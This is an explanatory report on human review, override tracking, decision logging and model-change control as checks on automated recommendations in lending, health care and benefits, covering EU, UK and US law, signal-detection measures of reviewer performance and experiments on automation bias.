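# Human override, decision logging and model-change control as checks on automated recommendations

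## What the four controls are and why the law relies on them

Many organisations let software recommend decisions about people. Banks use it to judge loan applications, hospitals to suggest treatments, employers to rank candidates, and public agencies to pick out benefit claims for checking. The recommendation may be a score, a ranking, a flag or a proposed decision. A human reviewer then makes the formal decision and can accept or reject the recommendation. Organisations apply four controls to this process: human review, tracking of the cases in which reviewers depart from the software, a log of each decision, and a procedure for changing the model. All four are meant to secure the reviewer's independence, which here means that the reviewer can depart from the recommendation when the case calls for it, and does so in practice.

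### From the score to the letter

Suppose a nurse applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's software takes in her income, debts and repayment history and produces a score of 571 out of 1,000. The bank's cut-off is 600, so a loan officer's screen shows "decline" beside the score. The officer sees in the file that the nurse came back last year from a long spell of work abroad. Her credit history is thin for that reason, and the officer has to judge whether it has any bearing on her ability to repay. The officer clicks on a decision, and the bank sends a letter.

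In human review, a person examines a single recommendation before it takes effect and can accept or reject it. Review is meant to catch cases the software gets wrong, whether because someone mistyped a figure or because the model never received a crucial fact. An override is a decision by the reviewer that departs from the recommendation, such as granting a loan that the software recommended refusing.

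In override tracking, the bank counts overrides across many files, often with the officer's reason for each, and calculates the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers override. Managers use the rate to look for officers who accept every recommendation without scrutiny and officers who override the software out of habit or favouritism. The model's builders can also use the overrides as a list of cases in which someone reviewing the file thought the model was wrong.

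A decision log records what the software recommended in the nurse's case, what the officer saw and did, and when. It should stop the bank from constructing a justification months later, when she complains, and it gives an auditor a record to examine besides the officer's memory. The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, will require the systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically.

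Change management is the procedure by which an organisation tests, approves, records and, if necessary, reverses changes to a model, its data, its thresholds or the software around it. It begins before the nurse applies, when the bank chooses the cut-off of 600. If the bank raises the cut-off to 620, or retrains the model on newer loans, some later applicants will get a different recommendation from the one they would have got before, but the officer's screen will look the same. A sound procedure includes validation, meaning tests by people who did not build the model. It guards against mistakes that reviewers are poorly placed to notice because each of them sees only one file at a time.

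The sequence is much the same in a benefits office, except that a flag for undeclared income replaces the score and a caseworker replaces the loan officer. In both settings, much depends on where the human reviewer comes in the sequence. If the software rejects every application below 400 before anyone opens it, those applicants get no human review. The ICO's *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*, older guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, told organisations to find the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the effect on the person. Under that approach, someone who only types data into the system does not count as a reviewer. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* also excludes specialists who helped configure the model, because their work ends long before any decision about a real applicant.

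### Automation bias

An officer who reads "decline" before opening the file already has the software's recommendation in mind when reviewing it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, which are following incorrect advice, from errors of omission, which are failing to act because nothing prompted it. The loan officer makes an error of commission by refusing the nurse even though a payslip in the file shows that the income on the screen is wrong. Approving a forged application because the software didn't flag it would be an error of omission.

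Urgency strengthens the tendency because it leaves less time to consider anything else. Accurate software strengthens it too. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the researchers Mosier and Skitka for the point that people trust accurate systems more, and that the more they trust a system, the less likely they are to detect its failures. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, observed in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that operators may also decline to override because they fear the consequences if the recommendation later proves correct. The EDPS regards a process as equivalent in effect to an automated one if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the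 system is operating autonomously. This is practical advice rather than a reading of the law, and the legal tests draw the line in different places.

### The legal tests

The person's role matters legally because several bodies of law impose duties, or grant exemptions from them, depending on what that person does. The best-known test is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan or a stopped benefit would ordinarily qualify. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the affected person has expressly consented, the processing is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. An organisation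 that relies on consent or contract must at least let the affected person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on the word "solely". The article does not specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated, and courts have had to determine when a score influences the outcome so strongly that producing it counts as the decision itself.

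In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, the Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. An early compromise draft in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes talks with the other EU institutions as the next step. The GDPR amendments are not law, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

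The United Kingdom has already replaced its version. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, inserts Articles 22A to 22D into the UK GDPR. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Credit scoring is profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, so an officer's heavy reliance on the score counts against the bank. Ministers may also make regulations specifying which kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

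The ICO considers human involvement meaningful if a person can affect the decision before it applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Involvement is not meaningful if the person simply applies the system's output without considering whether it was appropriate. The same Act sets a different test for the intelligence services, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A loan officer who clicks "accept" on every file without reading any would satisfy that test, because the opportunity was there, but this would not count as meaningful involvement under Article 22A.

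*Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider, usually the company that develops a high-risk system, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide in any situation not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control.

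The article also names automation bias, but it only requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. In the loan officer's case, a developer can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how many files the officer must clear in an hour.

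American law addresses the question through product regulation. A 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, took some clinical decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA interprets this exclusion in guidance dated 29 January 2026, which replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. Software must meet four criteria to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram trace, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support or make recommendations to a health care professional. Under Criterion 4, it must also be intended to enable that professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

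For software to meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the required inputs, the data behind the algorithm and the results of clinical validation. It also recommends that the software show what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including missing values. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. For example, a program used to plan a lung transplant by estimating the risk of death within 90 days of the operation can stay outside device regulation. A program that predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care, cannot.

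The guidance is not binding, but the criterion comes from the statute. It depends on intention and includes no measure of how often clinicians actually review the basis of a recommendation, so a product could be exempt whether they study its explanations carefully or never read them. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone because the Digital Omnibus has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators split the AI part of the package from the GDPR part and passed it first so that it would take effect before that date, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. According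 to its recitals, the duties were delayed because technical standards were late and national authorities were set up slowly.

The new date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act is 2 December 2027. Annex III includes credit scoring of individuals, decisions on public benefits, and recruitment. For AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives both dates.

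If a system was on the market or in service before the relevant date, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, whose providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private bank has no such deadline. If it installs its credit model in 2026 and never changes the design significantly, the duties may never apply to that model. Change management therefore has a new legal function, because the bank's own record of what it changed, and how much, will be the natural evidence of whether the Act applies, although the bank has a reason to call a change small.

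### What an organisation gains by saying that a person decides

If a bank officer truly makes the decision, the bank does not need any of the three exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR and does not owe the nurse the rights that the article attaches to them, but the rest of the regulation still protects her.

In the UK, what an organisation gains by putting a person in charge of a decision now depends on the data. The new Article 22C lets a bank fully automate a loan decision based on ordinary financial data, provided that it informs the applicant about the decision and allows her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Putting an officer in charge spares the bank little more than those safeguards. A disability benefit claim relies on health data, so Article 22B forbids a solely automated decision unless the claimant has given explicit consent, or unless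 a contract or the law provides a basis and there are also reasons of substantial public interest. An agency that cannot meet those conditions needs a caseworker whose involvement is meaningful, or at least appears to be.

American software developers have an incentive to keep their products exempt from device regulation, which can include FDA review before sale. Lawyers at the firm Katten, writing in the National Law Review, advised developers who want the exemption to design their products around the FDA's clarifications and to invest in labelling and interfaces that support independent clinical judgment. This is sensible advice, and the explanations may well help doctors. But developers earn the exemption through the product's design and labelling, before any doctor has disagreed with a recommendation.

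The AI Act gives the least support to the same claim. Article 14 expressly covers systems that supply recommendations for people to decide on, so a credit score remains high-risk even when an officer makes the final decision. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, but a provider who uses the exemption must still document the assessment and register the system under the Act. The exemption does not cover any listed system that profiles people, as the nurse's credit score does.

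In data protection law, at least, the organisation itself first classifies whether a decision is solely automated. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public sector, identifies two roles for human review, which helps to determine that classification and is also a compliance task in its own right. An organisation can claim the legal benefit of human review as soon as it adds a reviewer to its process chart, but a reviewer who reads files and has the standing to disagree costs money on every case. The cheaper option is performative oversight, which exists in policy and procedure but does not change decisions when it should. Demonstrable oversight has an effect on decisions that an outsider can verify from evidence. The ICO lets employers choose between meaningful human involvement and the safeguards for automated decisions. Most of the employers it examined believed that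 they had meaningful involvement, but the evidence pointed to solely automated decisions.

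## What an independent reviewer would have to do, and how it could be measured

An employer can believe that its reviewers are independent and still be wrong, because a job description shows little about what happens when the software makes a mistake. Researchers in several fields have tried to state what a person needs to catch a wrong recommendation. Psychologists also have a method for measuring how well someone catches such errors, which helps explain why the override rate alone is a poor guide.

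### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. It sets four conditions for a person's oversight to be effective, each of them necessary and all four together sufficient: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The loan officer has it if clicking "approve" leads to a loan. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give control, such as a broken stop button or a workplace where nobody acts on what the reviewer does. If a manager routinely changes the officer's approvals back to "decline", the officer has a pseudo-option. An option can be real even if it is unattractive, so requiring twenty minutes of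 paperwork for each override would leave the officer's causal power intact but give the officer a good reason not to use it.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. In the nurse's case, the officer needs to know that a thin credit history lowers the score and that the nurse has been working abroad. The officer also needs to know about the system's input, because understanding the score won't reveal a mistyped income. Sterz and colleagues point out that the AI Act's list of what overseers must be able to do covers the system's output but doesn't mention its input.

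A person with self-control can choose any of the available courses of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can take away self-control, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the high rankings of applicants of colour may have power, knowledge and self-control, but still makes the outcome worse. Ordinary conflicts of duty also do damage. For example, a human resources manager may have to correct unfairness in a ranking while inviting only the best candidates to interview, and the only available correction may be to invite people who look weaker on paper.

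Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions can make them more attentive. But if they have to file a report only when they override a recommendation, they may accept a doubtful one because they have no explanation ready. A bank could reduce that imbalance by also asking for reasons on a sample of acceptances.

The design of the job also matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which people checked an AI system's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses. This was a qualitative study of how people experienced the task, and it did not measure how many errors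 they would miss at work.

The four conditions are hard to apply because they are matters of degree. Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access as "sufficient" knowledge and deliberately leave open how much is sufficient in a given setting. A bank cannot tell from the definition whether six minutes a file is enough, so it has to find out whether officers with that much time catch wrong recommendations.

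### Hits, misses and the threshold for objecting

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying human oversight with signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from background noise. Here the signal is an error in the software's output. Overriding a wrong recommendation is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Overriding a correct recommendation is a false alarm. Accepting a correct recommendation is called a correct rejection, because the reviewer has rightly rejected the idea that something is wrong.

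The theory separates two things that a simple count of mistakes runs together. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The threshold, also called the criterion or response bias, is how much evidence of an error the reviewer wants before objecting. In the standard model, the evidence that a reviewer perceives varies from file to file along a bell curve. The curve for wrong recommendations has the same spread as the curve for right ones but a higher average. If h is the share of errors caught and f the share of correct outputs wrongly overridden, then

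sensitivity: d′ = z(h) − z(f)

threshold: c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of zero. A high c belongs to someone who objects only on strong evidence. Benk (2026) describes the costs of both extremes for an analyst who confirms suspects: a low threshold raises the risk of false accusations, while a high one can delay an urgent intervention.

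The distinction affects which fix is likely to work when a bank finds a problem. Officers with low sensitivity may need better information, more time or more training. Officers with a high threshold may notice that something is wrong but say nothing, perhaps because they expect trouble if the software turns out to be right, so a better explanation on the screen would do little to help. An officer without causal power will appear in the figures to miss errors, even those the officer notices.

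*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) further divides successful monitoring into the availability, detection and interpretation of information. The nurse's payslip may be in a system that the officer cannot open. It may be available on the fourth tab, but the officer may overlook it. Or the officer may read it and wrongly conclude that it covers an old job. All three failures result in a miss, but each needs a different remedy.

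Unfair recommendations are harder to treat this way. Langer and colleagues note that someone must first choose a standard of fairness, because without one there is no fact about which outputs are errors. Many kinds of unfairness also can't be seen in a single file. If the software scores people with foreign work histories 30 points too low, each refusal may look defensible, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares groups across many decisions.

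### What an override rate conceals

The override rate depends on the reviewer and on the software. If e is the model's error rate, then

override rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f

The first term counts the wrong recommendations the reviewer overrides, and the second counts the correct ones the reviewer overrides. If a model is wrong in 5% of 10,000 yes-or-no cases, 500 recommendations are wrong and 9,500 are right. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and overrides 1% of the correct recommendations makes 300 good overrides and 95 bad ones, 395 in all. The 200 missed errors and 95 new ones add up to 295 wrong decisions, compared with 500 without review.

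Suppose another reviewer picks 395 files at random and reverses the recommendation in each. About 20 of those recommendations will have been wrong and about 375 right. This reviewer has the same override rate, 3.95%, but leaves about 855 wrong decisions.

The table adds two reviewers with the same sensitivity as the one who catches 60% of errors (a d′ of about 2.6) but different thresholds.

| Reviewer | Errors caught (h) | Correct outputs overridden (f) | Overrides | Wrong decisions left |
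|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | 0 | 500 |
| Slow to object | 30% | 0.1% | 162 | 357 |
| Worked example | 60% | 1% | 395 | 295 |
| Quick to object | 83% | 5% | 888 | 562 |
| Random | 4% | 4% | 395 | 855 |

The reviewer who is quick to object catches the most errors and still leaves the bank worse off than no review would. Errors are rare here, so even a small rate of false alarms applies to a very large number of correct recommendations. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if e·h is greater than (1 − e)·f. With a 5% error rate, h has to be more than 19 times f. The reviewer in the worked example is already close to the best threshold for that level of sensitivity, since moving it could bring the total down only to about 292. Any large improvement would have to come from being better at telling right from wrong. (These totals treat every mistake as equally bad. A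 hospital that fears missed cancers far more than extra scans would sensibly accept more false alarms.)

A change in the override rate over time is no easier to interpret. Suppose the bank's rate falls from 3.95% to 2.18%. This would happen if a better model made errors in only 2% of cases and the reviewer stayed just as good, but also if the model stayed the same and the reviewer's catch rate dropped from 60% to about 25%.

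If the model's error rate is known, the override rate limits what review can have achieved, because a reviewer cannot have corrected more errors than there were overrides. If the software made 500 errors and the reviewer overrode 50 recommendations, at least 450 errors got through. An override rate of zero therefore shows that review corrected none of the model's known errors. A healthy-looking rate is much weaker evidence that review worked. With 395 overrides, the number of wrong decisions left could be anything from 105, if every override corrected an error, to 895, if every override replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong decision.

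### Tests that measure more

Estimating h and f requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and live records often lack that information. A bank that refuses the nurse never learns whether she would have repaid. Three kinds of test address this problem to different degrees.

In a blind-first test, the reviewer studies the file and records a decision, then sees the software's recommendation and makes a final decision. The order matters because of anchoring, the pull of a number or suggestion already seen. Sterz and colleagues explain that a judge who sees a high risk score tends to notice the facts that fit it. The bank can compare the blind decision with the final one. If reviewers disagree with the software in 100 files and then switch to its answer in 97, their first judgements had almost no influence on the outcome.

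Reviewers who switch to the software's answer may be correcting their own mistake. Agreement between a reviewer's first decision and the model proves little if both relied on the same wrong income figure. Blind-first review also takes more work, since a person must go through the whole file, and officers who know they can revise everything a minute later may give the first decision little thought. The method is probably most useful on a sample of files, with an independent panel to judge the cases in which people changed their minds.

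An organisation can measure the software's influence more directly by randomly varying the recommendation in simulated cases. Suppose 200 loan officers assess the same fictional file in a training exercise, and a random half see "decline" while the other half see "approve". If 70 of the 100 who see "decline" refuse the loan, and only 30 of the 100 who see "approve" do, the recommendation accounts for the 40-percentage-point difference in refusal rates, apart from chance differences between the groups.

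A shift of zero would not be ideal, because it would mean that the officers were ignoring the software even when it was right. Independent officers would be swayed more by right recommendations than by wrong ones. The exercise should therefore use files with known answers, so that the bank can measure how much wrong recommendations worsen decisions and how much right ones improve them. It should not include real applicants, because some would receive deliberately bad recommendations.

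Seeded-error tests measure the catch rate directly. The bank mixes files with known wrong recommendations and files with correct ones into an officer's queue, and stops decisions on the planted files before they take effect. The share of seeded errors that the officer overrides estimates h. The correct files are needed to estimate f, and without them an officer who overrode everything would get a perfect score.

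The seeded errors need to resemble those the software really makes, including failures to flag something. A good result on obvious errors, such as an income with an extra zero, shows little about whether officers would notice that the model has misread a period abroad. The frequency of seeded errors also matters, because officers may be more suspicious when one file in five contains a planted error than when real errors turn up once in twenty files. According to Sterz and colleagues, training people on system errors can also help them recognise such errors later, which is a reason to run the tests regularly. It is also a reason to change the types of error, because otherwise the bank will end up measuring how well its officers remember the last test.

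Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers catch 18 of 30 seeded errors, the observed catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 42% to 75%. For the 10,000 cases above, with f fixed at 1%, that means between 220 and 385 wrong decisions. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take around 370 seeded errors. If ten officers saw three seeded errors each, the result would be almost useless for judging any one of them.

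Measuring the false-alarm rate takes even more data because small differences in it matter so much. Even if the reviewers make no false overrides in 100 correct files, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors leaves 485 wrong decisions out of 10,000, which is barely better than no review.

### Design, operation and effect

Auditors of financial controls usually ask whether a control is well designed and, separately, whether it operated as intended during the period under audit. A reviewer of human oversight also needs to ask whether it improves decisions. At the bank, the design is sound if the officer has the authority to approve a loan against the recommendation, access to the file, enough time and suitable training. The control operates as intended if officers open the files and record their reasons, and their overrides are carried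 out. It improves decisions if officers correct wrong recommendations more often than they overturn right ones.

A control can succeed at one of these stages and fail at another. A bank may have an excellent policy that officers ignore because they have 90 seconds a file, so a well-designed control fails in operation. The reviewer who overrides 395 random files might pass a check on operation by typing a plausible reason into each record, while adding 355 errors. Conversely, a conscientious officer may in principle correct many mistakes in an office that keeps no usable records, so an outsider cannot confirm it.

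Performative oversight can therefore pass a review of its design, and sometimes a review of its operation too. Demonstrable oversight requires evidence that it has an effect and that the effect is beneficial. A reviewer who is quick to object changes many decisions, which an outsider could verify, but makes the overall result worse. The EDPS calls human involvement "effective" only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Gaube and colleagues similarly judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

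*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes a choice between simple checklists, which may not work, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources in every setting where people oversee AI. This helps to explain why organisations and regulators might settle for less than evidence that oversight works. A regulator could reasonably use a checklist to screen many organisations for basics such as an override button, and keep seeded tests for the decisions with the gravest consequences. It should then avoid calling oversight effective where it has used only the checklist.

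### The case against relying on a reviewer

Some critics think that requiring human review does harm in itself. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. It argued that the policies therefore legitimise flawed and controversial tools and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm those tools cause. A right to override is not enough for quality control, because it does not by itself make people override the wrong recommendations and leave the correct ones in place.

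The claim about human ability is empirical, and Green's evidence for it dates from 2021–22 or earlier. The claim about legitimacy could hold even if reviewers catch many errors. Suppose that caseworkers at a benefits agency, working without software, would get 250 of the 10,000 cases wrong. The agency then adopts the 5% model with the reviewer from the worked example, who removes 205 of the software's errors but leaves 295. Claimants are worse off than before, and if the agency would not have bought the software without the promise of a human check, that promise led to the 45 additional errors. If the unaided caseworkers had made 400 errors, the same arrangement would have been an improvement. To answer Green, an agency therefore has to compare the reviewed decisions with its staff's performance before the software arrived, as well as with the software's performance without review.

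Green wants agencies to carry that burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and provide empirical evidence for any proposed human oversight. The public would then review and approve the case democratically. This seems only partly right for government, since public approval of every minor tool would be slow. A private bank has no equivalent procedure, although its supervisor could demand the same evidence.

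Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing human oversight before anyone has settled what would make it effective, and they cite studies in which operators caught automated systems' errors. They also describe a method in which software offers a short list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. On certain tasks, people and software together were more accurate when the person had to choose from the list. This is good evidence that a person can add something, but it is hard to use as evidence for independence because the gain came from restricting what the person could decide.

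*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people assign responsibility for an event to someone who had only limited control over an automated system. Elish developed the idea from high-profile accidents and the media coverage of them. An Observer column, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, applies it to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber car. Whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

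The four conditions can be used to test such blame. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible only if they have causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. If the loan officer had 90 seconds and no access to the payslip, it is a mistake to blame the officer for the refusal of the nurse's loan, and the responsibility lies with whoever set the workload and designed the screen. But Elish's cases are accidents that were plain to see. A wrongly refused loan may never come to light, so in a bank it could be more common for nobody to be blamed. Accident cases cannot show how often reviewers become scapegoats for bad recommendations.

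### Designing the role, and distrusting it

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price respond to this kind of criticism in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), arguing that lawmakers should state what they want the person to do and design the role accordingly. AlgoSoc lists eight possible purposes, including correcting errors, giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the people affected, usefully slowing the system down, preserving jobs, bearing liability and signalling that some regulatory work has taken place.

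Stating the reviewer's purpose makes it possible to choose the right measure. Catch rates and false alarms suit a reviewer whose job is to correct errors, but they would be a poor test of a caseworker whose job is to hear a claimant out and explain the decision, since the caseworker might do that well without ever overriding the software. An organisation should commit to a purpose in advance, because otherwise it could pick one after seeing the results, for example by claiming that reviewers who caught no errors were there to protect dignity. Article 14 of the AI Act also limits the choice. It says that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so a reviewer who serves only as a signal would not meet that requirement.

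Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives, and asks how institutions can allow for it. Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can change the initial decision, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards. The loan officer belongs to the first group, and auditors and appeal bodies to the second. Laux applies six principles from democratic theory to overseers: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

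Laux acknowledges that the principles can conflict. Under periodical mandates, an organisation would rotate its auditors so that they do not go easy on a client to win repeat business. But rotation also removes people just as they have learned how the system works. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

Collective decisions guard against a single corrupt or biased reviewer, but they can improve accuracy only slightly or even reduce it. Suppose that each reviewer has a 60% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and examines every file independently. One reviewer would leave about 295 wrong decisions. Two reviewers, at twice the cost, would leave about 269 if either can override the software and about 321 if both must agree to override. Real pairs would probably make some of the same mistakes, and each reviewer may relax because the other is checking. Gaube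 and colleagues found this risk of diffused responsibility between two designated overseers when they applied their framework to a hiring case.

Laux largely accepts Green's demand for evidence where there is a workable benchmark, as there is for deaths and injuries. Fundamental rights are harder, because people disagree about what a fair outcome is, and a written justification can create "illusions of normative certainty". Seeded tests have the same problem, because someone has to decide what counts as unfair before planting an unfair recommendation. An organisation could start by testing for mistyped incomes and overlooked payslips, which don't raise this difficulty. Laux found no duty to run such tests in the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, which required competent and well-trained overseers but no empirical proof that their oversight worked.

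## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

Researchers have tested whether bankers, recruiters, doctors and members of the public catch wrong recommendations. They usually controlled what the software recommended so they could compare decisions made after good advice, bad advice or none. Wrong recommendations mostly made decisions worse, even among specialists, and several popular remedies helped little. Deference to software is only part of the problem, though, since bankers and recruiters in one large experiment mostly relied on their own judgment and still discriminated.

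### Bankers and recruiters

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, ran that experiment and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. Each also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to send back to the lender.

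The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group worked alone, another saw the fair model's grades, and a third group saw the generic model's grades. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. They also told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

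The warning made no visible difference, as participants were equally likely to follow either model. Those who worked alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and, according to the paper, became discrimination against women with the generic one. The JRC's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), makes a more cautious claim about gender, finding discrimination against women mainly among male participants. Both report that the generic model moved choices against Italians.

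The participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed a coin. Most of them would have earned more by accepting every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. In an early summary, the EU Policy Lab (2024), the JRC team behind the study, said that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

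These participants ignored some of the advice, but they resisted the discriminatory model no more than the fair one, although they knew which one they had. They also rated the two models as equally fair. How much they said they had relied on the software was not significantly related to how often they followed it, so a bank may learn very little by asking its loan officers whether the score influences them.

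The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants for an hour each. The interviewees distinguished their own biases from those of their company and of society. They saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals often put company interests before fairness. The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well.

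This suggests that reviewers may leave a wrong recommendation in place for reasons that have little to do with attention. A loan officer may notice that the score treats people with foreign work histories harshly, assume the bank wants this, and leave the score alone. Thirteen volunteers are enough to show that this motive exists, but not how common it is. The experiment could not test the motive because the participants were not reviewing recommendations for an employer.

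Adding up numbers for a few euros is also very different from employment. The JRC measured discrimination across many choices and did not label any individual recommendation as wrong, so the study does not show how often reviewers caught wrong recommendations.

### Doctors who received wrong diagnoses

A randomised trial in Pakistan comes closer to a seeded-error test. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran from June to August 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

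Doctors offered error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Those offered flawed advice also chose the right leading diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. Use of the software was optional, and about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

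The averages probably understate the damage in the cases that contained errors, which were only half of the total. If the two groups performed equally well on the other half, the loss where the advice was wrong was about 28 points. However, the comparison group had correct advice, so the gap includes the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. Separating the two would have required a third group working without the software.

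*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic task with 223 health professionals. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice pushed their accuracy below what they achieved unaided, so at least some of them would have got the answer right without it.

In the best-known study of specialists, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group of radiologists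 rated correctly.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

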